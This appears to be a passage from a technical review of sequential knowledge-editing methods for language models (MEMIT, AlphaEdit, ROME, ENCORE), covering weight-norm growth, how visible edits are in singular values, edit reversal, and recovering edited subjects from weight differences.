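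When the norm of W has grown a lot, we can use it to bound the size of ΔW. If the norm is c times its original value, then by the triangle inequality, ‖ΔW‖ is between c − 1 and c + 1 times the original norm.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit over 10,000 edits

The most detailed measurements come from Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, later published as *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*. They compared MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit by writing 10,000 facts from CounterFact or zsRE into GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, in 100 successive batches of 100. They tested each model on six general tasks after every 1,000 edits.

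MEMIT and AlphaEdit both changed layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and to about twice with AlphaEdit, while the norms in other layers did not change. If the figures are taken as ten and two, the norm of the accumulated ΔW was between 9 and 11 times the original norm for MEMIT and between 1 and 3 times for AlphaEdit, so AlphaEdit's was at most a third as large.

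After 10,000 CounterFact edits, however, MEMIT's efficacy was 49.7 percent, no better than chance, while AlphaEdit's was 72.7 percent. The MEMIT-edited model's weights had grown most, but it no longer reproduced its edits, so MEMIT's norm probably reflects that collapse as well as the normal size of its updates.

Besides its null-space projector, AlphaEdit has a ridge term and a term for earlier edits, while the MEMIT objective in this study has neither. Either term could explain the smaller norm. Yang and colleagues found nearly the same editing scores with and without the projector, so these two terms seem more likely causes, but none of these studies removed them one at a time and measured the norm.

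Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues think these editors succeed through norm growth. A layer with larger outputs has more influence on the answer, an effect they call importance hacking. Across 30,000 Wikipedia examples, layer 8 of the unedited Llama-3-8B accounted for about 1 percent of the summed lengths of all the outputs. Its share rose to 7 percent after AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent after MEMIT. The five layers edited by MEMIT together accounted for 85 percent, which left the rest of the model with little influence.

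A larger W doesn't have to produce larger outputs on ordinary text, however, if the growth is in directions that such text hardly uses. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) tracked four editors, including ROME and MEMIT, and found that the norm of the edited matrices always rose, while the average length of the activations fell. Both studies may be right, since this one measured a length and the other a share of the total. But they show that importance hacking doesn't follow from the weight norm alone.

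### What a norm constraint changes

To test whether norm growth causes the damage, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added a penalty of λₙ‖ΔW‖² to MEMIT's objective. The update becomes

ΔW = R Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The new term adds λₙ to every eigenvalue of λC. This has little effect in directions that are common in ordinary text, but it stops MEMIT from making large changes in the rarest ones. In the third case above, with λ = 1, MEMIT's update without the new term has a norm of 332 and writes 99.7 percent of the residual. Setting λₙ to 1 reduces the norm to 0.48 and the share to 52 percent. AlphaEdit's figures were 0.50 and 50 percent, so a size penalty has almost the same effect here as a null space with a ridge.

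The full method, ENCORE, combines the penalty with early stopping. Editors normally keep optimizing the target value after the model starts giving the new answer. On Llama-3-8B, single EMMET edits gave the new answer an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.49 for facts that the unedited model could already recall. ENCORE stops optimizing once the answer is the most probable token in every context used for the optimization, or a few steps later. This should shorten the residual and so make the weight update smaller, because every update formula here is proportional to the residual.

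With λₙ set to 10 or 20, the CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits were:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.04 | 79.91 | 57.90 |
| | MEMIT with norm constraint | 93.89 | 80.90 | 58.00 |
| | ENCORE | 93.21 | 78.04 | 59.95 |
| | AlphaEdit | 88.58 | 70.33 | 56.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 81.04 | 64.67 | 60.95 |
| | MEMIT with norm constraint | 90.94 | 81.31 | 59.73 |
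| | ENCORE | 92.57 | 82.64 | 60.43 |
| | AlphaEdit | 61.10 | 55.86 | 53.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 49.68 | 49.29 | 51.31 |
| | MEMIT with norm constraint | 85.72 | 77.08 | 58.45 |
| | ENCORE | 88.77 | 78.19 | 60.07 |
| | AlphaEdit | 72.67 | 63.44 | 52.90 |

The constraint restored MEMIT's performance on Llama-3-8B, improved it on Llama-2-7B and barely changed it on GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT was already working. But on zsRE, after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the constraint lowered MEMIT's efficacy from 96.45 to 90.40.

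Weight norms in Llama-3-8B grew much less with ENCORE than with MEMIT, and the edited layers' share of the outputs stayed close to its level in the original model. General abilities also held up over the full 10,000 edits, although on this model that required both the norm constraint and early stopping. This is good evidence that an editor can limit the accumulated weight change without projecting edits into a null space and still write facts successfully.

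The same penalty didn't help EMMET. On Llama-2-7B, a penalty weight of 20 lowered specificity from 58.07 to 54.36, and a weight of 100 lowered all three scores, with no appreciable gain in general abilities. The study doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that EMMET fits its edits exactly, and an exact fit can't be smaller than the minimum size for its keys and residuals. A penalty can bring the update closer to that minimum but not below it.

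### How small updates add up

Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on the norm of W as edits accumulate, assuming that the residuals and keys never exceed a fixed length and that the keys cover every input direction. These limits explain why the term for earlier edits matters so much. ROME, MEMIT and EMMET lack this term, so each new update can be as large as the last and the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits.

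An editor that protects earlier edits adds their keys to the matrix it inverts. After t edits, the eigenvalues of that matrix have grown roughly in proportion to t, so the next update can be only about 1/t as large as the first. The limit on the total weight change therefore grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is logarithmic and reaches 5.2 after 100 terms and 9.8 after 10,000. For the versions that reproduce a single batch exactly, the limit doesn't grow with the number of edits.

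This slower growth comes from protecting earlier edits, whether or not the editor uses a null space. Adding the same protection term to MEMIT would give it a logarithmic limit too. Trimming each update afterwards, as RECT does, does not change the underlying editor's growth rate.

These are worst-case limits, and the assumption about residuals is questionable. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, a larger W led the optimization to longer target values, and writing those values enlarged W again. If the squared length of the new values rises faster with ‖W‖² than that of the old ones, each edit multiplies ‖W‖² by a factor slightly above one, so ‖W‖² grows exponentially. Measurements of MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J fitted an exponential curve well, though this part of the study replaced C with the identity matrix.

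The feedback also explains why AlphaEdit's ridge doesn't stop the growth. Its ceiling is a fixed fraction of ‖R‖, so it rises when the residuals do. ENCORE's formula has the same weakness if each batch starts from the previous batch's weights, because it then penalizes the size of each step rather than the total distance from the original model.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* proposes interrupting the feedback by rescaling every target value to the average length on the unedited model. This average, estimated from 1,000 trial edits, is about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-J. On single edits, the rescaling left MEMIT's efficacy unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one point. Over 20,877 CounterFact edits of Llama-3-8B, made one at a time, it raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 66.27 to 97.95 and kept the norm of W close to its original value.

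ΔW can grow even when the norm of W stays stable. For example, suppose an edit replaces the value (5, 0) with (0, 5) for a key of length one. Under the simplified update with C = I, the norm of W stays the same, but ΔW has a norm of 7.1. The rescaling probably keeps ΔW much smaller than it would be with runaway growth, but the published ratios don't show how small.

### RECT, PRUNE and the comparison still to be made

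RECT never enlarges an individual update, and PRUNE usually shrinks a very large one. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* tested both on Llama-3-8B, applying edits one at a time, and neither prevented runaway growth in the norm of W. The study counts the model as collapsed at the first checkpoint where its overall CounterFact score is 60 or lower. The model collapsed at 400 edits with MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, and at 4,000 with AlphaEdit. The norm of W rose rapidly before the collapse with all four methods.

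Rescaling the target values delayed the collapse to 1,500 edits for MEMIT and PRUNE and 1,400 for RECT, while AlphaEdit passed 20,000 edits without a collapse. With these editors, controlling the length of the values they wrote delayed the collapse more than trimming the update afterwards did.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* found that another kind of restriction, protecting the main singular directions of W, can limit growth. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the edited matrix in layer 3 grew much less with this protection than without it. But this result, too, measures the edited matrix and not the weight difference.

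At 400 or 10,000 edits, either AlphaEdit or MEMIT has already failed, so the failure could account for some of the difference in the size of their updates. GPT-J allows a better comparison because MEMIT and AlphaEdit were almost equally successful when Fang and colleagues used them to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into it. RECT had a similar efficacy, at 98.80, but its generalization was only 86.58, about nine points below MEMIT's, so it may have written its facts less strongly. None of the studies discussed here reports the norm of ΔW for these three runs, but anyone who repeats them could compute it by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones.

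## Is the edit less visible in the singular values?

A large weight difference spread over thousands of weak components can be harder to recognize than a small one that consists of a single strong component. An examiner who has the original model can look for such components in ΔW itself. Otherwise, the examiner has to find them in the edited matrix, where they are mixed with everything the model learned in training.

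### Counting components in ΔW

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all produce a ΔW of rank one when they edit a single fact. *O-Edit* (2024), a paper on another sequential editor, notes this for ROME and MEMIT. For a batch of N facts with independent keys and residuals, MEMIT and EMMET produce a ΔW of rank N, and so does AlphaEdit if the keys are still independent after projection. AlphaEdit's null-space projection therefore doesn't hide the low rank of the edit.

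Projection can reduce the rank of the update if it removes the only difference between two keys. For example, if P removes the first input direction, the keys (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) both become (0, 1, 0), so editing two facts produces a rank-one update. C⁻¹ would keep the keys distinct because it never removes a direction completely. The lower rank is unlikely to matter on Llama-3-8B, since P removes only a few dozen of 14,336 directions.

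The rank roughly counts edited subjects, because several facts about one subject share a key. After 2,000 edits to different subjects, ΔW for an edited layer of Llama-3-8B, where values have 4,096 entries, would have about 2,000 nonzero singular values and about 2,100 zeros. In GPT-2 XL, where values have 1,600 entries, no zeros would be left. (RECT and FisherEdit usually raise the rank to the maximum even for one fact.)

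Two updates with the same singular values can still affect different parts of W. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* describes a way to measure this. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the output and input directions of W's own components, any update can be written as

ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,  where αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ ΔW vⱼ

Large coefficients for small i and j mean that the update changes what W does along its strongest directions. An examiner needs the original W to compute the coefficients.

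### How rounding blurs the rank

Published models usually store weights in 16 bits, so ΔW rarely has rank exactly N. In the bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers are 0.4 to 0.8 percent apart, and saving an edited weight rounds it to the nearest one. These small rounding errors don't follow the edit's low-rank pattern, so they generally give ΔW full rank.

Here is ROME's toy update again, with an error of 0.01 in two entries:

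```
exact:    0.75   1.5    0        rounded:   0.75   1.5    0.01
          1      2      0                   1      2.01   0

singular values:  2.80 and 0     singular values:  2.80 and 0.008
```

The rank is now two, but the first singular value is over 300 times the second. An examiner should therefore sort the singular values and look for a large gap instead of counting those above zero.

We can estimate the gap in Llama-3-8B. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, their combined Frobenius norm is about 0.15 percent of the norm of W. A random matrix of this shape has its norm spread over 4,096 singular values, so the largest is only about 2.4 percent of the norm. If one edited fact changes the matrix by 1 percent of W's norm, the edit's singular value is over 250 times the largest one from rounding. If 1,000 facts share the same total norm equally, each of their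 singular values is still about nine times the largest one from rounding.

In real batches, facts with similar keys or residuals produce some very small singular values, which can fall below the rounding errors. The position of the gap then gives a lower limit on the number of edited subjects. AlphaEdit narrows the gap if its update is smaller than MEMIT's, but its projection doesn't remove the gap. Float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller.

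The unedited layers can help separate rounding from editing. Converting a whole model to a lower precision changes every layer slightly, and the differences in the unedited layers show how large the rounding errors are without an edit. If the original and edited models use the same 16-bit format, rounding leaves the unedited weights unchanged. It also erases the edit's smallest changes, so a very weak edit would partly disappear.

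### Where the edit appears in the edited matrix

For an examiner without the original, whether the edit shows up among the largest singular values of W + ΔW depends on its strength compared with W's own components. Take a matrix with two inputs and three outputs, and an edit of strength s that writes to the third output:

```
W =  4   0      ΔW =  0   0      W + ΔW =  4   0
     0   1            0   0                0   1
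     0   0            0   s                0   s
```

| Strength s | Singular values of W + ΔW | Component with the edit | Its cosine with the edit's output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.05 and 4 | First | 0.995 |
| 2 | 4 and 2.24 | Second | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 4 and 1.12 | Second | 0.45 |

A strong edit becomes the first component almost unchanged. A weaker one ranks below W's own components and mixes with them. Removing the first component would then delete old knowledge and leave the edit in place.

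In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues measured this for single ROME edits on CounterFact. They split each edited matrix into its rank-one components and used cosine similarity to compare each component's direction with that of the true update. Their matrices have one row for each entry of the key, so the rows they compare correspond to columns in the formulas above. The similarities therefore describe the output side, which carries the new answer and not the subject.

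| Component | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In GPT-2 XL, the first component points in nearly the same direction as the edit. In GPT-J, the edit appears mainly in the first two components, and in Llama-3-8B no component matches it well on average. The standard deviations for Llama-3-8B are as large as the averages (0.35 for the second component), so some edits probably do match one component closely. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern as GPT-J, with lower values.

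The edited matrices in the GPT models also had unusually similar rows, because more than 80 percent of the rows in ROME's update pointed the same way. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose from about 0.0001 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the edited relation. In GPT-J, it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. These values are far enough above those of all unedited layers that an examiner could find the edited layer without the original weights. In Llama-3-8B, about half the rows in the update pointed one way and half the opposite way, so their effects cancelled and the average stayed near zero.

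### Removing the strongest components

If an edit lies in the strongest components, deleting them should restore the old answer. Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits by removing the top k components from each edited matrix, for k from 0 to 15. They measured reversal accuracy, the share of prompts for which the most probable next token was again the same as the unedited model's.

| Model | Reversal, k = 1 (%) | Best reversal (%) | Edits still present, k = 15 (%) |
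|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87 | 94 | 1 |
| GPT-J | 32 | 80 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 80 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 63 | 25 |

In Llama-3-8B, the edit could be largely removed even though no single component resembled it. Removing one component had almost no effect, but removing 15 of 4,096 restored most answers. The KL divergence between the model's full next-token distribution and the original model's also fell from 10.1 to 0.6. On six language tasks, the model performed as well after this removal as before it. Results were similar for a corrected version of ROME and for a second dataset with more varied facts.

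The removal also gives a test for whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues had the models continue 100 Wikipedia passages as k varied from 0 to 15 and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how reliably the test would classify a single suspicious model, particularly a Llama model, where the difference is smaller.

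MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several layers, and Youssef and colleagues removed the top k components from all of them. They tested single facts, batches of 1,000, and sequences of ten batches of 100:

| Model | Editor | Facts | Best reversal (%) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1 | 94 | 11 |
| | AlphaEdit | 1 | 81 | 475 |
| | AlphaEdit | 1,000, one batch | 81 | 550 |
| | AlphaEdit | 1,000, sequential | 81 | 465 |
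| | MEMIT | 1,000, sequential | 81 | 750 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 1 | 80 | 14 |
| | MEMIT | 1,000, one batch | 59 | 105 |
| | MEMIT | 1,000, sequential | 59 | 125 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 1 | 80 | 15 |
| | AlphaEdit | 1 | 64 | 2,162 |
| | AlphaEdit | 1,000, one batch | 63 | 1,065 |
| | AlphaEdit | 1,000, sequential | 62 | 1,165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 1 | 63 | 10 |
| | MEMIT | 1 | 55 | 33 |
| | MEMIT | 1,000, one batch | 47 | 1,065 |
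| | MEMIT | 1,000, sequential | 49 | 565 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 1 | 75 | 54 |
| | MEMIT | 1,000, one batch | 67 | 490 |

AlphaEdit's edits were much harder to remove than ROME's. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the projection, which they think makes edits less prominent in the strongest components. But unlike ROME, AlphaEdit also spreads the fact over five layers and limits the size of each update with a ridge term. Either difference would move an edit down the ranking of components, as in the toy example, even without a projection.

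The comparison with MEMIT is more informative, since both editors spread their edits. The study tested both on the same model only once, using GPT-2 XL with 1,000 sequential edits. The best reversal was 81 percent for each, and MEMIT's edits required removing 750 components, compared with 465 for AlphaEdit's. This is evidence that the projection is not the main reason, although it comes from a single model.

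The best k is also a rough measure of where an edit lies, because accuracy often changes little over a wide range of k. For example, with single MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was already 51 percent at k = 19, compared with 55 percent at the best k. For ROME, the study tried only values up to 15, so the best k could be higher.

For AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, the best k is 2,162, which means removing more than half of the components in each edited layer. The old answer may then return because the other layers can supply it without much help from the five edited layers, rather than because the edit is gone. To separate these explanations, one could remove the same number of components from the unedited model and count how many answers change. The check on language tasks covered only the removal of 15 components after ROME edits.

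### Reading the new answer from the matrix

Youssef and colleagues also trained a decoder, EditScope, to recover the new answer from an edited matrix without a prompt about the fact. They put an edited matrix in its usual place in the language model, gave the model a fixed input of five new tokens with random embeddings, and trained one layer to output the new answer. Because the input never changes, the model can get the answer only from the matrix.

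They trained it on 600 edited matrices, covering 20 relations such as "place of birth" and "official language". They then tested it on 300 other edits of these relations and 330 edits of relations it hadn't seen:

| Editor | Model | Correct answers, seen relations (%) | Correct answers, unseen relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
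| | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

This is the largest difference between editors in these tests. Spreading the edit over several layers can't fully explain it, because the decoder decoded MEMIT's edits of Qwen2.5-7B as well as ROME's. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the model. ROME tends to give the new answer an excessively high probability, which probably makes it easier to decode.

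However, the study didn't run the decoder on MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits of the same model, and the scores for MEMIT alone vary by 25 points between two models. The information that the decoder failed to find may still be in the weights AlphaEdit changed, since the edited model gives the new answer when someone asks about the subject. A decoder trained differently might find it.

A simpler classifier could often identify the relation of a ROME edit. Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a logistic regression on 50 examples of each relation. With two possible relations, it was right for 99 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL, 96 percent in GPT-J and 92 percent in Llama-3-8B. With 30 relations, its accuracy was 65, 57 and 27 percent, compared with about 4 percent for random guessing.

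Training the decoder and the classifier requires many edited matrices with known answers, which the study created by editing the original model. The trained decoder can run without the original matrix, but an examiner who trains it this way must already have that matrix and could subtract it from the edited one to work with ΔW.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Removing whole components reverses all edits, including useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only chosen edits. They assume the examiner knows which subjects and relations to reverse but has neither the original model nor a list of the other edits.

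Their method keeps the weaker components of the edited matrix fixed and works on the strongest r, with r = 256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in the larger models. Each of these components has an output vector u and an input vector v. The method multiplies every entry of both vectors by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales each vector to its original length:

```
u′ = g ⊙ u, rescaled to the length of u
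v′ = h ⊙ v, rescaled to the length of v

W_reversed = weaker components + Σ σ u′v′ᵀ
```

Here σ is the component's singular value and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates start at 0.9. Training adjusts them to make the model's predictions on rephrased prompts about the chosen facts match those of a reference model with all r components removed, while changing the hidden states at tokens other than the subject's last one as little as possible. The method treats entries whose gates fall towards zero as sensitive to the edit. For editors that change several layers, it starts at the highest edited layer and works down.

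Jiang and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SimIE, a method that adjusts successive ROME updates to act more like one batch. In their main experiments, they wrote 100 facts into a model and reversed 50. They also wrote 1,000 facts with every editor except ROME, which works poorly at that scale, and again reversed 50. The table shows the CounterFact results. For the facts chosen for reversal, it gives the percentage of predictions that match the unedited model. For the other facts, it gives the percentage that match the edited model.

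| Model | Editor | 100 edits: chosen facts | 100 edits: other facts | 1,000 edits: chosen facts | 1,000 edits: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96 | 74 | – | – |
| | SimIE | 98 | 73 | 92 | 36 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 84 | 79 | 61 |
| | AlphaEdit | 84 | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 76 | 84 | – | – |
| | SimIE | 74 | 80 | 81 | 63 |
| | MEMIT | 59 | 55 | 30 | 28 |
| | AlphaEdit | 50 | 57 | 55 | 44 |

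With 100 edits, the method could often reverse the chosen facts while keeping most of the others, particularly for editors that change one layer. With 1,000 edits, it lost many more of the other facts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a few edits occupy different entries of the strongest components, but that edits overlap more as their number grows. Reversing one fact at a time usually preserved the others better than reversing 50.

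These results are weaker evidence about where edits are stored than they may seem. In Llama-3-8B, the method has about 9.4 million gates in each edited layer, so it could easily write a counter-edit instead of finding the old one. In most cases, a baseline reversed the edits about as well without looking for them, by using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the reference model.

The gates also fit the wording of the training prompts more closely than the facts themselves. For the 100 ROME edits, Jiang and colleagues tested the prompts originally used for editing, which were not used to train the gates. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the old prediction for 59 percent of the chosen facts and Llama-3-8B for 46 percent, compared with 96 and 76 percent on the rephrased prompts.

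### Differences between editors and between models

The reference models allow a fairer comparison of editors than the gates do, because Jiang and colleagues trained nothing and removed the same number of components for every editor on a given model. The next table shows how often the prediction for a chosen fact matched the unedited model's after this removal, across 100 CounterFact edits, with the figure before removal in brackets.

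| Model | ROME | SimIE | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 95 (21) | 97 (18) | 83 (47) | 83 (33) |
| GPT-J | 81 (31) | 81 (24) | 40 (35) | 40 (36) |
| Mistral-7B | 84 (31) | 78 (33) | 63 (24) | 55 (33) |
| Llama-2-7B | 89 (21) | 85 (26) | 60 (13) | 60 (25) |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 (28) | 72 (30) | 61 (21) | 51 (26) |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ by at most 10 points on any model, whereas the score for either editor varies by 43 points between models. The choice of model therefore matters more here than whether the editor used a null space. The number of edited layers also matters. ROME, which edits one layer, scores 12 to 41 points higher than MEMIT, which edits several. SimIE also edits one layer, and its score is close to ROME's.

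Some of the variation between models may come from the fixed cut-off. On GPT-J, removing 512 components restored hardly any answers after MEMIT edits, while Youssef and colleagues got their best results on that model by removing only 105 to 125. Removing 512 may have damaged the model's original answers along with the edits.

On zsRE, the differences between editors mostly disappeared. Removal restored at least 97 percent of the original predictions for every editor on GPT-J, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3-8B, however, it restored 79 percent for ROME, 81 for SimIE, 57 for MEMIT and 44 for AlphaEdit.

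On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's edits were harder to remove than MEMIT's in all four comparisons. With 100 edits, the gap was 10 points on CounterFact and 13 on zsRE, and with 1,000 edits, it was 7 and 4 points. Each score is based on only 100 facts, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a small real effect on this model. The projection is an unlikely cause if it is as close to the identity as Yang and colleagues found, but the ridge term could explain the effect.

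## Can the edit be traced to its editor and its subject?

The decoder that Youssef and colleagues trained to read new answers from edited matrices failed on AlphaEdit's edits. But it was given only the edited matrix and was trained to find the answer, which belongs to the column side of an edit. An examiner who also has the original matrix can subtract it from the edited one and study the row side, which depends on the subject. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a method for identifying the edited subjects.

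The method is presented as a privacy risk. Suppose a developer edits a model to remove somebody's phone number and publishes the new version. The old version still contains the number, and comparing the two can reveal whose number was removed, so an attacker could ask the old version for it. An auditor could use the same method to check that an edit changed only what the developer announced.

### From the weight difference to a list of subjects

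The method works because a key depends much more on the subject than on the sentence around it. Sun and colleagues tested this with ten well-known people, including Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and ten sentences about topics such as birthplace, occupation and religion. At the lowest edited layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the vectors for each person were very similar across all ten sentences. An examiner can therefore approximate a subject's key without knowing the prompt the editor used.

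MEMIT's update, in the form derived earlier, ends in C⁻¹. Multiplying it by C cancels that factor:

ΔW·C = R(λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ

Every row of ΔW·C is a linear combination of the edited keys. If the keys are linearly independent and so are the residuals, the row space equals the span of the keys. That span doesn't depend on R or λ, so the examiner doesn't need to know the new answers or how heavily the editor weighted old knowledge.

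The examiner then proceeds in four steps:

1. Take ΔW from the lowest edited layer and use its rank as N, the number of edited subjects.
2. Split ΔW·C into rank-one components. The input directions of the N nonzero components form the columns of a matrix V, which describes the span of the edited keys.
3. Put each candidate's name into a fixed sentence ("The mother tongue of … is"), run the original model, and record the key k at the name's last token.
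4. Score each candidate by ‖Vᵀk‖/‖k‖ and select the N candidates with the highest scores.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's key and the span, so it is 1 for a key inside the span and 0 for a key at right angles to it. The lowest edited layer is the best place to look because nothing below it has changed, so the original model still produces the keys that the editor used, apart from differences caused by using a different sentence.

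We can try this on the first ROME toy update, where C has diagonal entries 4, 1 and 1 and the edited key is (2, 1, 0):

```
ΔW =  0.75   1.5   0        ΔW·C =  3   1.5   0
      1      2     0                4   2     0
```

Both rows of ΔW·C are multiples of (2, 1, 0), so the edited key's direction is back. Suppose that the fixed sentence gives a slightly different key for the edited subject, (2, 1, 0.3), and that the list contains two other candidates:

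| Candidate | Key | Score using ΔW·C | Score using ΔW alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject | (2, 1, 0.3) | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Other subject A | (1, 2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Other subject B | (0, 1, 2) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Without the multiplication by C, the examiner would name the wrong subject.

### What P does to AlphaEdit's score

AlphaEdit's update for a single batch ends in KᵀP, so its rows already lie in the span of the projected keys and the examiner can take V from ΔW directly. Sun and colleagues project each candidate's key before scoring it:

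score = ‖VᵀPk‖ / ‖Pk‖

P changes only the denominator of the score, from ‖k‖ to ‖Pk‖. It has no effect in the numerator because ΔW = ΔW·P, so the columns of V lie inside P's range, PV = V, and VᵀPk = Vᵀk. Leaving P out would multiply the score by ‖Pk‖/‖k‖, which could change the ranking only if P removed a larger share of some candidates' keys than of others'.

In the toy case, using P changes the ranking. P removes the first input direction, and AlphaEdit's update has a row space spanned by (0, 1, 0). With P, the three candidates score 0.96, 0.89 and 0.45, so the edited subject comes first. Without P, they score 0.44, 0.82 and 0.45, and the edited subject comes last because most of its key lies in the removed direction. Omitting P probably matters less in a real model. The few dozen directions that P removes on Llama-3-8B may account for much of a key's length, but names in the same sentence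 probably lose similar shares.

This may explain why the examiner needs surprisingly little text. By default, Sun and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. They then tried fewer samples on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, drawn from Wikipedia and two other text collections. Recall reached its final level at 100 samples for MEMIT and was already at its peak with 10 for AlphaEdit.

With MEMIT, an inaccurate estimate C′ changes the recovered span from that of K to that of C′C⁻¹K, so the error affects the directions that the examiner compares every candidate with. With AlphaEdit, those directions come from ΔW alone. An inaccurate projector P′ affects only the normalization if it keeps every direction that the editor's P kept. If it removes a few of them, the numerator also changes slightly. Ranking the candidates without a projector would directly test this explanation.

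AlphaEdit's projection P erases part of the evidence about which subject was edited. Sun and colleagues prove that changing a key only in the directions P removes leaves ΔW the same, as long as the residual doesn't change. Nobody can recover that part of the key from ΔW, or use ΔW to distinguish two subjects whose keys differ only in those directions.

### How often the method names the right subjects

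Sun and colleagues tested GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each run they drew facts at random from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE, and the subjects of those 2,000 records were the candidates. MEMIT and AlphaEdit wrote 10, 50 or 100 facts in one batch, and ROME wrote one. Recall is the share of edited subjects that appear among the N highest-ranked candidates, averaged over five runs. Picking 100 candidates at random would give a recall of 0.05.

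They compared this white-box method with a gray-box one, which puts each candidate into the same fixed sentence, runs the original and the edited model, and measures how far their next-token predictions differ. It then names the N candidates with the largest differences. With 100 facts, the recall was:

| Model | Dataset | MEMIT, weights | MEMIT, outputs | AlphaEdit, weights | AlphaEdit, outputs |
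|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| | zsRE | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| | zsRE | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CounterFact | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| | zsRE | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

AlphaEdit's projection gave the edited subjects no measurable protection against the white-box method. Across all batch sizes, recall from the weights was between 0.93 and 1.00 for both editors, and the difference between them was never more than 0.01 on the same model, dataset and batch size. The complete ranking was also nearly perfect. In separate runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 100 edited CounterFact subjects had an average rank of 50.8 with either editor, compared with a best possible average of 50.5.

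For ROME, recall from the weights was 1.00 on every model and both datasets. This is limited evidence because it covers only thirty edits, with five runs of one fact each per model and dataset.

The method also worked on the total ΔW after 2 to 10 successive batches of 100 facts, with recall between 0.95 and 1.00 for AlphaEdit and between 0.94 and 1.00 for MEMIT. We would expect this from the formulas, because each AlphaEdit update combines the projected keys of all facts written so far, and the keys entering the lowest edited layer don't change as edits accumulate. But the later results are easier to achieve by chance. After ten batches, 1,000 subjects have been edited, so random guessing would reach a recall of about 0.50 if the list still has 2,000 names.

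Sun and colleagues made the test harder by extending the list to 10 million candidates, using names from the film database IMDb, and tried to recover 100 facts written with MEMIT. Recall fell by at most three points and was never below 0.93. However, the added names belong to people, and many CounterFact subjects are places or organizations, which may be easy to tell apart from people. Sun and colleagues didn't run this test with AlphaEdit.

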